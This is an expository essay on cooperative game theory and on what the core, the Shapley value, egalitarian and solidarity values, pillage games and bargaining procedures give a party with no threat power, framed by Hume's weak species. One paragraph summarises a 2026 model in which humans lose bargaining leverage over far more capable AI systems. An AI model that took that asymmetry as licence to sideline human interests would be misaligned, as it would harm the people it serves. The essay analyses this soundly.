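# What bargaining and coalition theory predicts for a party with no threat power

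## What it means to have no threat power

Bargaining theory and coalition theory are branches of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use them to work out how parties will, or should, divide what they can produce together. In most of these models, a party's share depends on its threat power, which is its ability to make another party worse off if they reach no agreement, either by harming that party or by withholding something it needs. A party with no threat power is a limiting case. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a famous description of it in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), almost two centuries before the mathematics was developed.

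Hume imagined a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could not resist them and could never make them feel its resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain how people treated them, and they could own nothing against their masters' will. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote, and compassion would be the only check on what people did to them.

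To show that justice comes entirely from its usefulness to the public, Hume imagined circumstances in which it would be useless. Nobody would need property if nature supplied everything in abundance, or promises if everyone cared for strangers as much as for themselves. He saw no crime in shipwreck survivors grabbing whatever keeps them alive. The rules of justice restrain the strong only where breaking them brings some inconvenience, so they lapse with the weak species, which can cause none. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier reads the passage as a claim that only rough equals belong to a society, and that their interests help to settle the conventions from which duties of justice arise.

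Hume applied this reasoning to real groups. He thought animals were clearly in this position toward humans. Europeans, he said, had been tempted to imagine that the native peoples of America were in the same position toward them, and had abandoned both justice and humanity. He thought men acting together were strong enough to keep women from owning property, but that women could commonly "break the confederacy" and win a share of the rights men held. A party weaker than all the strong parties combined may therefore do well if it can set some of them against the others.

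The imaginary creatures would not necessarily live badly either. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, argues from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that Hume thought a duty of humanity could bind as strictly as a duty of justice. For Hume, a father who wilfully neglects his children deserves as much blame as a man who refuses to pay a debt. Parishes in eighteenth-century Britain had a legal obligation to relieve the destitute out of local property taxes, and Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen this as humanity written into law. What the weak received would still depend on the feelings of the strong, not on anything the weak could do. The question for bargaining theory is how much a party with no bargaining strength gets if the strong divide things by bargaining strength alone, and what would have to be true of the strong, or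 of their circumstances, for it to get more.

### Five sources of bargaining strength

"Leverage" can mean at least five different things, and a party can have one without the others.

The most familiar source of threat power is producing something other people want. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967) described a landlord who owns a cornfield and does no work, and peasants who own no land. Without the peasants the landlord has no crop, so the peasants can expect part of it.

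A hotel guest who threatens to post a damaging review may get a refund even though she produces nothing for the hotel. Her bargaining power comes from her ability to do harm, which Hume's creatures lack by definition.

Being able to leave protects a party even when nobody would miss it. An employee with an offer from another firm need not accept less than that offer, even if her present employer could easily replace her.

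Some parties have a veto, meaning that no agreement can take effect without their consent. If three heirs inherit a house and the buyer insists on all three signatures, the heir who never paid for a repair can block the sale as easily as the one who lived there.

A locksmith who is the only one answering the phone on a Sunday night can charge more than she could on Monday morning for the same work, because on Sunday she is hard to replace. Shapley illustrated this with a market in which some traders each hold a right-hand glove and others a left-hand glove. A pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. If two traders hold right gloves and one holds a left glove, the two will undercut each other, and under competitive pricing a right glove sells for nothing, even though no pair can be made without one. Shapley noted that the larger group could gain the advantage by colluding.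 If five traders hold right gloves and four hold left gloves, the five could agree to keep two right gloves off the market, which would make right gloves scarcer than left ones.

Sources of bargaining strength are easy to confuse because they so often occur together, and some are worth little alone. Producing something gives a party no leverage if it cannot withhold what it produces. Hume described the life of his creatures as "servile obedience", so they may well have worked hard, but their masters could simply order the work. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, whose book *Strategic Justice* prompted Sugden's essay, instead defines the vulnerable as people who cannot, through their own efforts, add to what cooperation yields. His examples are infants, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. An enslaved farmhand is powerless in Hume's sense but not vulnerable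 in Vanderschraaf's, because he adds a great deal to the harvest. A severely disabled citizen who adds nothing to output is vulnerable in Vanderschraaf's sense but may still have some power through a vote.

In the limiting case, the weak party, H, has none of the five sources of bargaining power. H produces nothing that anyone wants. It cannot hurt anyone or resist if someone takes what it holds, and it would have nothing if it went off alone. No agreement needs its consent, and since nobody needs anything from it, nobody would need to replace it. Few real parties are this badly placed, but the case is useful because it removes every ordinary reason for giving H a share. Any share H still gets in a model must come from some further assumption, which can then be identified and examined.

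Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity as the weak party and asks whether humans can stay as well off as they were before AI once AI systems are far more capable than they are. Human leverage in the model comes from the AI's dependence on something humans supply, or from humans' ability to impose costs that are large relative to what the AI can produce. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that both shrink as AI capability grows. Bargaining then guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which is what they would get if talks failed, and this can be less than they had before AI. Mohseni also cites the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who expect humans and AIs to gain from repeated trade if AIs can own property and make contracts. They exclude the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything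 from humans".

### The characteristic function and the running example

To compute a share, one first has to put the parties' strengths into numbers. Cooperative game theory does this for each group of players, or coalition. Roberto Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) explains that the modeller takes as given what each coalition can obtain, and leaves out who speaks first and who knows what at each moment. Models that include such details can give very different results when the details change, and the cooperative approach tries to reach conclusions that do not depend on them.

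A game has transferable payoffs if the players can pass payoff to one another one for one, using something like money. A single number is then enough to describe what each group can achieve. The characteristic function lists these numbers, and v(S) is the number for group S.

Take two strong parties, A and B, together with H. A can make 40 alone and B can make 20 alone. Together A and B make 100, and H adds nothing to any group. The complete list looks like this:

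| Group without H | Its total | Same group with H | Its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | H | 0 |
| A | 40 | A and H | 40 |
| B | 20 | B and H | 20 |
| A and B | 100 | A, B and H | 100 |

Each number is a group's total, however its members split it. A and B make a total of 60 working apart and 100 working together, so cooperation adds 40. A player's marginal contribution to a group is how much the total rises when that player joins. When A joins B, the total rises from 20 to 100, a marginal contribution of 80. When B joins A, it rises from 40 to 100, a contribution of 60. H's marginal contribution is zero in every row, so game theorists call H a null player.

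A, B and H together have 100 to divide. They could split it all by giving 60 to A, 40 to B and nothing to H, or 50 to A, 30 to B and 20 to H. Choosing between these divisions requires a rule that isn't in the list, which game theorists call a solution concept. Different solution concepts can select different divisions from the same list.

Shapley defined v(S) as the amount that a group can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, so H can have possessions and still have an entry of zero. Suppose H lives in a hut with a garden, worth 5 in all, and A and B can take both whenever they like. H then holds them only by permission, the kind of tenure Hume described, and cannot be sure of keeping them. H's entry is therefore zero, and the 5 is already counted in what A and B can get.

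Shapley noted that the numbers will be too pessimistic unless the threats behind them take almost nothing from the threatener to carry out. If A had to put in effort worth 8 to seize a garden worth 5, A would leave it alone, and a zero for H would understate what H could expect to keep. The economist John Harsanyi worked out a modified function that accounts for such losses. The limiting case therefore assumes that taking from H is easy, as Hume did when he wrote that no inconvenience ever follows from the use of so settled a power. A party whose garden takes more effort to seize than it is worth already has a little ability to harm.

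The example makes two other assumptions. Payoffs transfer one for one, so A loses a full unit for every unit it gives H, however much A already has. The table's entries also include only what groups are able to get, not any fondness A might have for H. To include the gentle usage that Hume expected from humane masters, a modeller would have to change what A and B want.

### Predicting a division and judging it fair

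The solution concepts on this list can be used to predict how players will divide a payoff or to judge how they should divide it. Serrano calls these the positive and normative approaches. His example of the first is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. His example of the second is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of their marginal contributions over all the orders in which the group could form. He acknowledges that this classification may oversimplify and that authors disagree about it.

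The disagreement over how to read the Shapley value goes back to Shapley. His 1967 paper called it a "fair division" of the landlord's crop and compared it with the wages that competition would produce. He also wrote there, about a glove market, that the value gives the crowded side some credit for its bargaining power. When two right gloves face one left glove, each right-glove holder gets about 17 cents of the dollar and the left-glove holder about 67 cents. The 17 cents can be read as a judgement that each right-glove holder deserves something, since either glove would have completed the pair, or as a forecast that they will get something, perhaps by colluding. If right gloves then sold for nothing, only the forecast would be wrong. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes the value in a third way, as an evaluation of a player's prospects before play begins.

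A bargaining procedure that Serrano reports gives some support for using the Shapley value as a forecast. A player chosen by lot makes a proposal, and the others accept or reject it in turn. After a rejection, there is some chance that the proposer must leave with nothing, and the others lose whatever he would have contributed. If the players look ahead and do not condition their behaviour on past rounds, their average payoffs equal the Shapley value. H gets nothing, because the others lose nothing when H leaves. This supports the forecast only for people who bargain under those rules.

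H's zero is therefore both a forecast and a fairness rule. The forecast is that A and B will keep the whole 100, and one could test it by observing people in their position. The fairness rule follows from Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. Observing what people do cannot refute that axiom. Someone who thinks an infant has a fair claim to food will reject it but can still believe the forecast.

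Philosophers have had much the same argument about Hume. Vanderschraaf raises what he calls the Vulnerability Objection, that a theory is not a proper theory of justice if it derives justice from mutual advantage and gives the vulnerable none of its benefits. Sugden answers that Hume was doing psychology. Hume wanted to explain why people feel bound by rules of property and promising, and that explanation can be right even if some duties have another cause. Others who based justice on cooperation accepted that their theories left some cases out. David Gauthier granted that animals and the congenitally handicapped fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. John Rawls set aside severe permanent disability, saying that no account of justice should be expected to cover every case of right and wrong.

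Vanderschraaf thinks they gave up too early. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, he argues that mutual advantage does not require every beneficiary to contribute, and he gives an example of a society whose rules protect members who cannot. Sugden accepts that such rules could hold, and thinks people might well extend an existing scheme of mutual aid to those unable to contribute. But he would attribute that to humanity, because a person able to give aid and a person unable to give it would never have made such a bargain with each other. In the running example, these two people are A and H, who together make 40, the same amount A makes alone.

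## The core: no one gets more than they add

A division of the 100 belongs to the core if no group of players could do better by walking away and sharing what it can make by itself. Formally, the players' shares must add up to v(N), where N is the set of all players, and the members of every group S must together get at least v(S). A single player counts as a group, so nobody in a core division gets less than they could make alone.

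Suppose someone proposes 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 for H. A and B would get 80 between them, but they can make 100 without H. They could leave H out and take 60 and 40, which is better for both, so the proposal is not in the core. H has no counter-offer. If H asked A to drop B, A and H would have only 40 to share, and A already expects 60 from the deal with B.

The same reasoning limits every player's share, whatever the numbers. Take any player, i. In a core division the other players together get at least v(N without i), or they would leave. All the shares add up to v(N). So i can get at most

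v(N) − v(N without i),

which is i's marginal contribution to the group of everyone else. For H this is 100 − 100 = 0. H must also get at least what it can make alone, which is 0 as well. H therefore gets exactly zero in every core division, and so does any null player in any game that has a core division.

A can get at most 100 − 20 = 80, and B at most 100 − 40 = 60. A will not accept less than 40, or B less than 20. The core of the running example therefore contains every division in which A gets between 40 and 80, B gets the rest and H gets nothing. The core does not determine how A and B split the remaining 40, which is the amount their cooperation adds.

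The proof assumes that the other players can reach an agreement without i and act on it. If A and B shared no language and H were the only interpreter, A and B could make only 60 without H, so H would no longer be a null player and could get as much as 40.

Business economists use the same limit to study firms. Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, call it a firm's "added value" and show that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than its added value. They trace positive added value to differences between a firm and other firms, so a firm with a perfect substitute is likely to capture little, however useful its product is.

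### Contributing something is not enough

In Shapley's glove market, one trader has a left glove, two traders have one right glove each, and a pair is worth a dollar. If either right-glove holder leaves, the other two traders can still make a pair, so he adds nothing and gets nothing in the core. The only core division gives the whole dollar to the left-glove holder. If one right-glove holder got 10 cents, the other two traders would have 90 cents between them and could make a dollar without him.

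A right-glove holder is not a null player, because he adds a dollar when he joins the left-glove holder alone. The core still gives him nothing, because it caps his payoff at what he adds once everyone else is there. The Shapley value also counts what he adds to smaller groups, so it gives him about 17 cents.

A right-glove holder gets zero because the other one can replace him. If the other loses his glove, the remaining right-glove holder and the left-glove holder need each other, and the core allows him anything from nothing to the whole dollar. If the two right-glove holders instead bargain as one party, together they add a dollar and can get up to that much. Neither change would help H, who adds nothing to the remaining players no matter who leaves, and would still add nothing after joining forces with another null player.

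In a large market, one new player can change the core abruptly. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right gloves, every left-glove holder gets a dollar and every right-glove holder gets nothing, because no single right glove is needed to make all 1,000 pairs. If one more left-glove holder arrives, the core allows any price for a right glove between zero and a dollar. Critics find this sensitivity hard to believe, and it is a good reason to doubt the core's forecast for someone who is merely replaceable. The forecast for H avoids this problem because H's limit is zero however many other players there are.

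### When no division is stable

Some games have no core division. If three players divide 100 by majority vote, any two of them can pass a division that gives them everything, so in a core division each pair would have to get at least 100. Adding up these requirements counts each player's share twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, but only 100 is available. If two players agree on 50 each, the third can offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and the player who loses out can then make a better offer to one of the others.

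Adding H, whose vote does not count, leaves the core empty. The proof that H gets zero does not apply here because it starts from a core division. Two voters could overturn a division that gave all four players 25, but they could also overturn one that gave H nothing.

The core is often empty in voting. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (Elkind and Pasechnik, 2008) restates the standard result that, in games where every group either wins or loses, the core is empty unless some player belongs to every winning group and so has a veto.

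Game theorists often turn to the nucleolus in such cases. For any proposed division, a group's complaint is the amount the group could make by itself minus the amount its members get. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. When the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies inside it.

Among the three voters alone, the nucleolus gives each 33⅓, so each pair gets 66⅔ and has a complaint of 33⅓. If H joins and gets 10 while the voters get 30 each, each pair gets 60 and its complaint rises to 40. Sharing H's 10 equally among the voters brings the complaint back down to 33⅓.

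The argument works for any null player. If H gets a positive share, a group's complaint is larger without H than with H by exactly that share, because H adds nothing to the group. The groups with the largest complaint therefore never include H, and moving a little from H to everyone else reduces the largest complaint. So the nucleolus gives H nothing, even when the core is empty.

*The nucleolus of large majority games* (Kurz, Napel and Nohn, 2013) treats it as already known that null players get zero in weighted voting. *The Positive Prekernel of a Cooperative Game* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 2000) proves a more general result about the prekernel, the set of divisions in which any two players have equally strong complaints against each other, and about a larger set that contains both the prekernel and the core. In every division in either set, each player gets at least their smallest marginal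 contribution and at most their largest. Both are zero for H, so H gets zero.

Players who can affect the result may also get nothing. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) restates a result that when some players have a veto, the nucleolus splits the prize equally among them and gives everyone else zero. Kurz and colleagues give an example with no veto. Five members of a body have four votes each, seven members have one vote each, and a motion needs 58% of the 27 votes, which means at least 16. Three large members and four small ones can pass a motion, so the small members can affect the result. The nucleolus still gives each large member a fifth of the prize and the small members nothing. With six or eight small members instead of seven, everyone gets a share in proportion to their votes.

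### Whether H's holdings are safe

H gets zero in all these games because its entry in the table is zero. Suppose H has a store of grain worth 10, in addition to the 100 that A and B can make. If nobody can take the grain, H's entry is 10 and the three together have 110. In the core, H then gets at least 10, because it has that much alone, and at most 10, because A and B can make the other 100 without it.

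If A and B can take the grain, it counts towards their entry, as H's hut and garden did, and the core gives H nothing. The core does not determine which table is right. The first table is based on the assumption that H's property is secure, which a party with no threat power cannot ensure by itself. The assumption is reasonable where courts and police guard the grain, but then H gets its 10 because of an enforcer who is not one of the players.

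*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) defines a class of games without that protection. In a pillage game, any coalition can take what a less powerful coalition holds, with certain success and without using up any resources. Power can depend on wealth, which changes with every seizure, so no fixed table can list what each coalition can obtain.

Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, work out the core when some players are stronger than others. A group's power is the sum of its members' wealth and built-in strength. Players can move from one division of wealth to another if those who would gain have more power before the move than those who would lose. Players whose holdings stay the same do not take sides. A division is in the core if no such move away from it is possible.

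If A, B and H have 100 to divide in this model, and their strengths are 80, 40 and 0, A and B can together take whatever H holds. Even if H held 99, its power would be 99 against their combined 121. The core contains only three divisions. A has everything, B has everything, or A has 30 and B has 70, which makes up for B's lower strength and gives each of them a power of 110.

The split between A and B lasts only because H has no strength. If H had a strength of 1, A and H together could overpower B by 111 to 110 and share what they took, and B and H could do the same to A. Kerber and colleagues prove that a balance between two players is in the core only if every other player's strength is exactly zero. With H at 1, the only core divisions would be the two that give everything to A or everything to B, so H would still get nothing in the core.

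Wealth brings power in this model, so H is not quite as helpless as Hume's creatures. If A's strength were 40 and B's 20, and H already held all 100, H's power would be 100 against their combined 60. That division would be in the core, but no division giving H only part of the 100 would be.

Weak players who could defend themselves together may still fail to do so. Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, describe one strong player facing three weaker ones. In four of the divisions that give the strong player nothing, the three weaker players together exactly match the strong player's power. None of the four is in the core, because two of the weaker players can rob the third in each one. The only core division gives the strong player everything.

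In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) leave coalitions out of their main model and let a stronger person take anything from a weaker one. They point out that the strongest person would get everything if there were no limit to what a person could consume.

Pillage can happen without fighting. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) gives the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates because the crews know they would lose. A model that assumes secure property would miss this kind of loss.

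### Effects on people outside the group

A group's actions can also help or harm people outside it, but the characteristic function leaves out these effects. Suppose H owns a meadow that nobody can seize, worth 10 when dry and 4 when the river floods it. A and B build a flood wall to protect the factory where they make their 100, and the wall also keeps the meadow dry. H gains 6 without adding anything to what A and B make.

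H's entry in the table could be 4 or 10, depending on what the modeller assumes A and B will do. If the entry is the amount H can guarantee whatever the others do, it is 4, since A and B might not build the wall. All three together can have 110, and A and B can have 100 without H, so H's core share can then be anything from 4 to 10. A and B could charge H up to 6 for a wall they were going to build anyway. If the modeller assumes that A and B will do what is best for them, they build the wall, H's entry is 10, and H keeps all 10.

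Game theorists differ on how a group should expect the other players to respond if it leaves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the α-core, which counts only what a group can guarantee itself whatever the other players do. This is the largest version of the core, since a group that expects the worst has fewer reasons to leave. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) argues instead that a group can expect the others not to act against their own interests, and proposes a stricter core on that basis. It also notes that effects on outsiders have led to many competing definitions of a stable outcome.

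The table can leave out harm in the same way. Suppose there is no flood and the meadow is worth 10 until waste from the factory reduces its value to 4. H can be sure of only 4, so its entry is 4. The three together have 104, and A and B have 100 without H, so the core gives H exactly 4. No entry shows that H has lost 6. A and B need not have intended harm, and they have not used the damage as a threat to get something from H.

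Rowat and Kerber describe an older alternative, the partition function, in which a group's number can depend on how the other players are grouped. With it, H's number could be 10 when A and B work apart and 4 when they run the factory together. H would still have only 4 once the factory opened, because it can't stop A and B from working together and has nothing to offer them for working apart.

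## The Shapley value and the rule that null players get nothing

The core leaves the split between A and B open, since A can get anything from 40 to 80. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, picks a single division by averaging each player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could arrive. With A, B and H there are six:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | H adds |
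|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| A, H, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| H, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, H | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| B, H, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| H, B, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 0 |

A adds 40 when it arrives before B and 80 when it arrives after B. The two orders happen equally often, so A gets 60. H adds nothing wherever it arrives, so it gets nothing.

For n players, one can write the same average as a sum over every group S that contains player i, where s is the number of players in S:

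φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which i's arrival completes exactly that group. For A and the group of A and B, the fraction is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one sixth, because only one of the six orders has B first and A second.

### Where the zero comes from

Shapley justified his value by showing that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. The list has several versions. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, state it with four:

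- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two, and multiplying every number in a game by a constant multiplies every share by it.
- The null player property: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

The running example is the sum of three simpler games. In the first, any group that contains A makes 40. In the second, any group that contains B makes 20. In the third, any group that contains both A and B makes 40. B and H are null players in the first game, so A gets the whole 40. A and H are null players in the second, so B gets the whole 20. In the third, H is a null player and A and B are symmetric, so A and B get 20 each. Adding up the three games gives A 60, B 40 and H 0.

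H's share of zero is therefore an assumption, made by the null player axiom, which gives players like H nothing. The other three axioms don't determine H's share, and dividing everything equally among the players satisfies all of them.

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without assuming that null players get nothing. He assumed efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, under which a player's share cannot fall unless one of its marginal contributions falls. In a game where no group makes anything, symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero. H's marginal contributions in the running example are the same as in that game, so its share must also be zero. Young proves this result instead of assuming it, but strong monotonicity already makes a player's share depend only on its own marginal contributions, so H gets nothing however rich A and B become.

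Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object that need, vulnerability or simply belonging to the group might also justify a share, and that the null player property would legitimise excluding unemployed people from social security. They cite John Rawls, for whom the claims of the worst-off do not depend on what they produce. But Rawls offers weaker support for the claims of people who can never contribute, because he set severe permanent disability aside.

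### Equal division and mixtures of the two values

Replacing the fourth axiom changes what H gets. René van den Brink proposed one replacement in a discussion paper, *Null or Zero Players* (2004), and then in a 2007 article. His axiom gives zero to any nullifying player, meaning one whose presence reduces the output of any group to zero, such as a saboteur who stops all production. H is not a nullifying player, since A and H still make 40 together. Van den Brink proved that the only rule satisfying this axiom and the other three is equal division, which gives each player 33.3.

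The condition on nullifying players gives H a third of the output. The proof splits the game into one piece for each group, in which that group makes its usual amount and every other group makes nothing. In the piece for A alone, B and H are nullifying players because any group that includes either of them makes nothing, so both get zero. A also gets zero, because all three together make nothing in that piece. Everyone gets zero in every other piece except the one for all three players, where they are symmetric and divide the 100 equally. The result therefore does not depend on what A, B or the pair could make without the others.

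A compromise is a weighted average of equal division and the Shapley value. Reinoud Joosten proposed these averages, called egalitarian Shapley values, in 1996. With one tenth of the weight on equal division, A gets 57.3, B gets 39.3 and H gets 3.3.

Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, characterise this family with a milder condition on null players, whose share must not be negative if the total is not negative. They also strengthen symmetry by requiring that a player who adds at least as much as another to every group gets at least as large a share. With efficiency and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums of games), these conditions allow exactly the egalitarian Shapley values. H can then get anything from 0 to 33.3, depending on the weight, which the axioms do not determine.

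*Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (van den Brink, Funaki and Ju, 2013) also derives the egalitarian Shapley values, but from a weaker form of Young's condition, together with efficiency, linearity and a version of symmetry. The weaker form requires only that a player's share not fall when neither its marginal contributions nor the total to be divided falls. H's share may therefore rise if A and B double their output to 200. With one tenth of the weight on equal division, it rises from 3.3 to 6.7.

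The null player neutrality of Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues is even less restrictive. Adding a second game in which H is a null player may change H's share, but any two such games with the same total must change it by the same amount. In the three simpler games of the running example, this means that H gets the same fraction of each total, whether A made it alone or with B. If that fraction is zero, the result is the Shapley value, and if it is a third, the result is equal division.

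Neutrality does not determine the fraction. Together with efficiency, linearity and symmetry, it allows any combination of the Shapley value and equal division whose weights add up to one, even if one weight is negative. A weight of −1 on equal division gives A 86.7 and B 46.7 and leaves H owing 33.3, which it does not have. A weight of 2 gives H 66.7, B 26.7 and A only 6.7, so the most productive player gets least. The conditions of Casajus and Huettner exclude both results.

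The weakened monotonicity condition implies neutrality, although Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues describe the two as logically unrelated. If H's contributions and the total are the same in two games, the condition means H cannot get less in either game than in the other, so H's share must be equal in both.

### Rules that share what cooperation adds

Under every rule that satisfies neutrality, H's share depends only on the total. Other rules also depend on how much A and B can make alone. Equal surplus division, for example, gives each player what it can make alone plus an equal share of the gain from cooperation. A gets 53.3, B gets 33.3 and H gets 13.3, a third of the 40 that A and B add by working together. If A and B could each make 50 alone, their cooperation would add nothing, and H would get nothing from the same total of 100.

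In *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (2013), Casajus and Huettner trace this rule to another replacement for the null player property. A dummifying player prevents cooperation in any group it joins, so the members make only what they would make alone. The replacement axiom gives such a player what it would make alone.

The solidarity value, which Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik proposed in 1994, goes back to the players who arrive in random order. Each new arrival gets the average marginal contribution of everyone in the group it has just joined, itself included, in place of its own. For H the calculation is:

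| H arrives | Orders | What each member adds to the group | H gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | H 0 | 0 |
| second, after A | 1 | A 40, H 0 | 20 |
| second, after B | 1 | B 20, H 0 | 10 |
| last | 2 | A 80, B 60, H 0 | 46.7 |

H's average over the six orders is (0 + 0 + 20 + 10 + 46.7 + 46.7) / 6, or about 20.6. The same method gives A 43.9 and B 35.6. H gains most by arriving last, when both its partners are productive.

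*A class of solidarity allocation rules for TU-games* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2015) describes rules in which the first few players to arrive keep what they add, and the rest pay their contributions into a mutual fund and split it equally. Suppose only the first arrival keeps its contribution. If A comes first, it keeps 40, and B and H share 60. If B comes first, it keeps 20, and A and H share 80. If H comes first, it gets nothing, and A and B share 100. H gets 23.3 on average.

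| Rule | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, one tenth on equal division | 57.3 | 39.3 | 3.3 |
| Equal surplus division | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Solidarity value | 43.9 | 35.6 | 20.6 |
| Mutual fund after the first arrival | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

### Who would apply such a rule

Only the Shapley value's division is in the core. Even when H gets just 3.3, A and B have 96.7 between them and could have 100 by leaving H out. Under equal division, A could do better without B, because it can make 40 alone. If the Shapley value and equal division are mixed, A does better alone once equal division has more than three quarters of the weight.

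So whoever applies one of these rules has to be able to stop A and B from leaving. Béal and colleagues suggest reading an allocation as payoffs that a regulator gives to the players, and say that solidarity sometimes needs a regulator. Their example is health insurance, for which they cite Deborah Stone's argument that mutual insurance can hardly work without the coercive authority of a state, because competing insurers divide society into ever smaller groups of ever more similar people, and mutual aid disappears. A and B are such a group, and they lose nothing by insuring each other and leaving H uninsured.

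A state that taxes A and B to support H has much the same effect as these formulas, but it is a fourth party with power of its own. A and B could also adopt one of the rules themselves, as a family or a cooperative might. The rule would then last as long as they preferred it to keeping the 100, so H would depend on what Hume called humanity.

### Bargaining procedures that lead to these values

Game theorists have also looked for bargaining procedures that would lead selfish players to these divisions. If they found one that resembled real negotiations, a positive share for H would be a prediction as well as a proposal about fairness. Van den Brink and Funaki (2025) survey both kinds of work in *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution*.

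The procedure that Serrano reports in support of the Shapley value comes from *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996). A proposal passes only if every other player still in the game accepts it. After a rejection, the same players usually try again with a new, randomly chosen proposer, but sometimes the rejected proposer has to leave with nothing.

Suppose that after a rejection there is a 90% chance of trying again and a 10% chance that the proposer leaves. If A proposes, it offers B 38 and keeps 62. B accepts because rejecting would give it a 90% chance of continuing, with an average share of 40, and a 10% chance of making 20 without A, which is worth 38 on average. If B proposes, it offers A 58 and keeps 42. If H proposes, it has to offer A 60 and B 40, because they expect those amounts whether H stays or leaves, so H keeps nothing. Averaged over the three possible proposers,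 the shares are 60, 40 and 0.

H has more power here than in the limiting case. It proposes a third of the time, and no agreement can take effect without its consent, but neither power gains it anything. If H rejects an offer of zero, it can expect only zero from another round.

The result depends heavily on who has to leave. In a variant from the same work, the proposer stays after a rejection, and there is a 10% chance that one of the other players, chosen at random, leaves with nothing. On average, the players then get equal shares. *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2014) describes this variant in detail.

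If H proposes under these rules, it offers A 31 and B 30.5 and keeps 38.5. A accepts 31, although it could make 40 on its own, because refusing is also worth 31. If A refuses, there is a 90% chance of another round, in which it expects 33.3, a 5% chance that B leaves and A has to split 40 equally with H, and a 5% chance that A itself leaves with nothing. A loses its stand-alone 40 if it leaves, so H can put A at risk just by making an offer, which it could never do in the limiting case.

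The two versions can also be mixed. If the proposer is the one who leaves in nine out of ten departures and another player leaves in the remaining one, the average result is the egalitarian Shapley value with a weight of one tenth on equal division, and H gets 3.3.

Impatience can help H too. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López return to the original procedure, in which only a rejected proposer can leave, and assume that players prefer to agree sooner. If an agreement one round later is worth 99% as much as the same agreement now, H's average share is about 3.9. If it is worth 90% as much, H gets about 20. When H proposes, A and B will accept slightly less than 60 and 40 to avoid waiting, and H keeps the difference. Because H can then expect something from a later round, it no longer accepts nothing, and A and B have to give it a share to avoid the delay its refusal would cause. H's share rises as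 a rejected proposer becomes less likely to leave, and it approaches a third as that probability approaches zero.

A third procedure lets players bid for the right to propose. In the version by David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein, the winner pays its bids to the others and makes an offer. If anyone rejects it, the winner leaves with what it can make alone, and the rest start again. This procedure produces the Shapley value. Van den Brink and colleagues add a chance that all negotiations end after the first rejection. If that happens, the players who did not propose get nothing beyond the bids. They find that a higher chance of breakdown makes the outcome more equal.

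With a one-in-ten chance of breakdown, A and B expect 90 between them if they reject H's offer, so H can offer them 90 and keep 10. If A or B proposes, H gets nothing. The bids even out the advantage of proposing, so H ends up with a third of the 10, or 3.3. H gains from the chance that a failed offer will destroy what A and B could have produced without H.

The original procedures of Hart and Mas-Colell and of Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein give H nothing. The variants with other departures, impatience or a chance of breakdown do give selfish players a reason to pay H, so a positive share is a correct forecast for players bound by those rules. But the share depends on rules that keep A and B from signing a contract without H, and that make refusing H's offer either delay them or risk output that does not depend on H at all. In the limiting case, A and B could meet separately and have their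 100 without H, and H could not stop them or make them come back.

The Shapley value is not a safe forecast for A and B either. In *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, McQuillin and Sugden (2016) studied a procedure closely based on Faruk Gul's from 1989. They found that Gul's condition was not enough to guarantee an equilibrium that supports the value, so they had to look for a different one. H's zero has better support than the 60 and 40 for A and B, because the core also gives H zero, for reasons that do not depend on who speaks first or who has to leave.

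## Nash bargaining: what happens if talks fail

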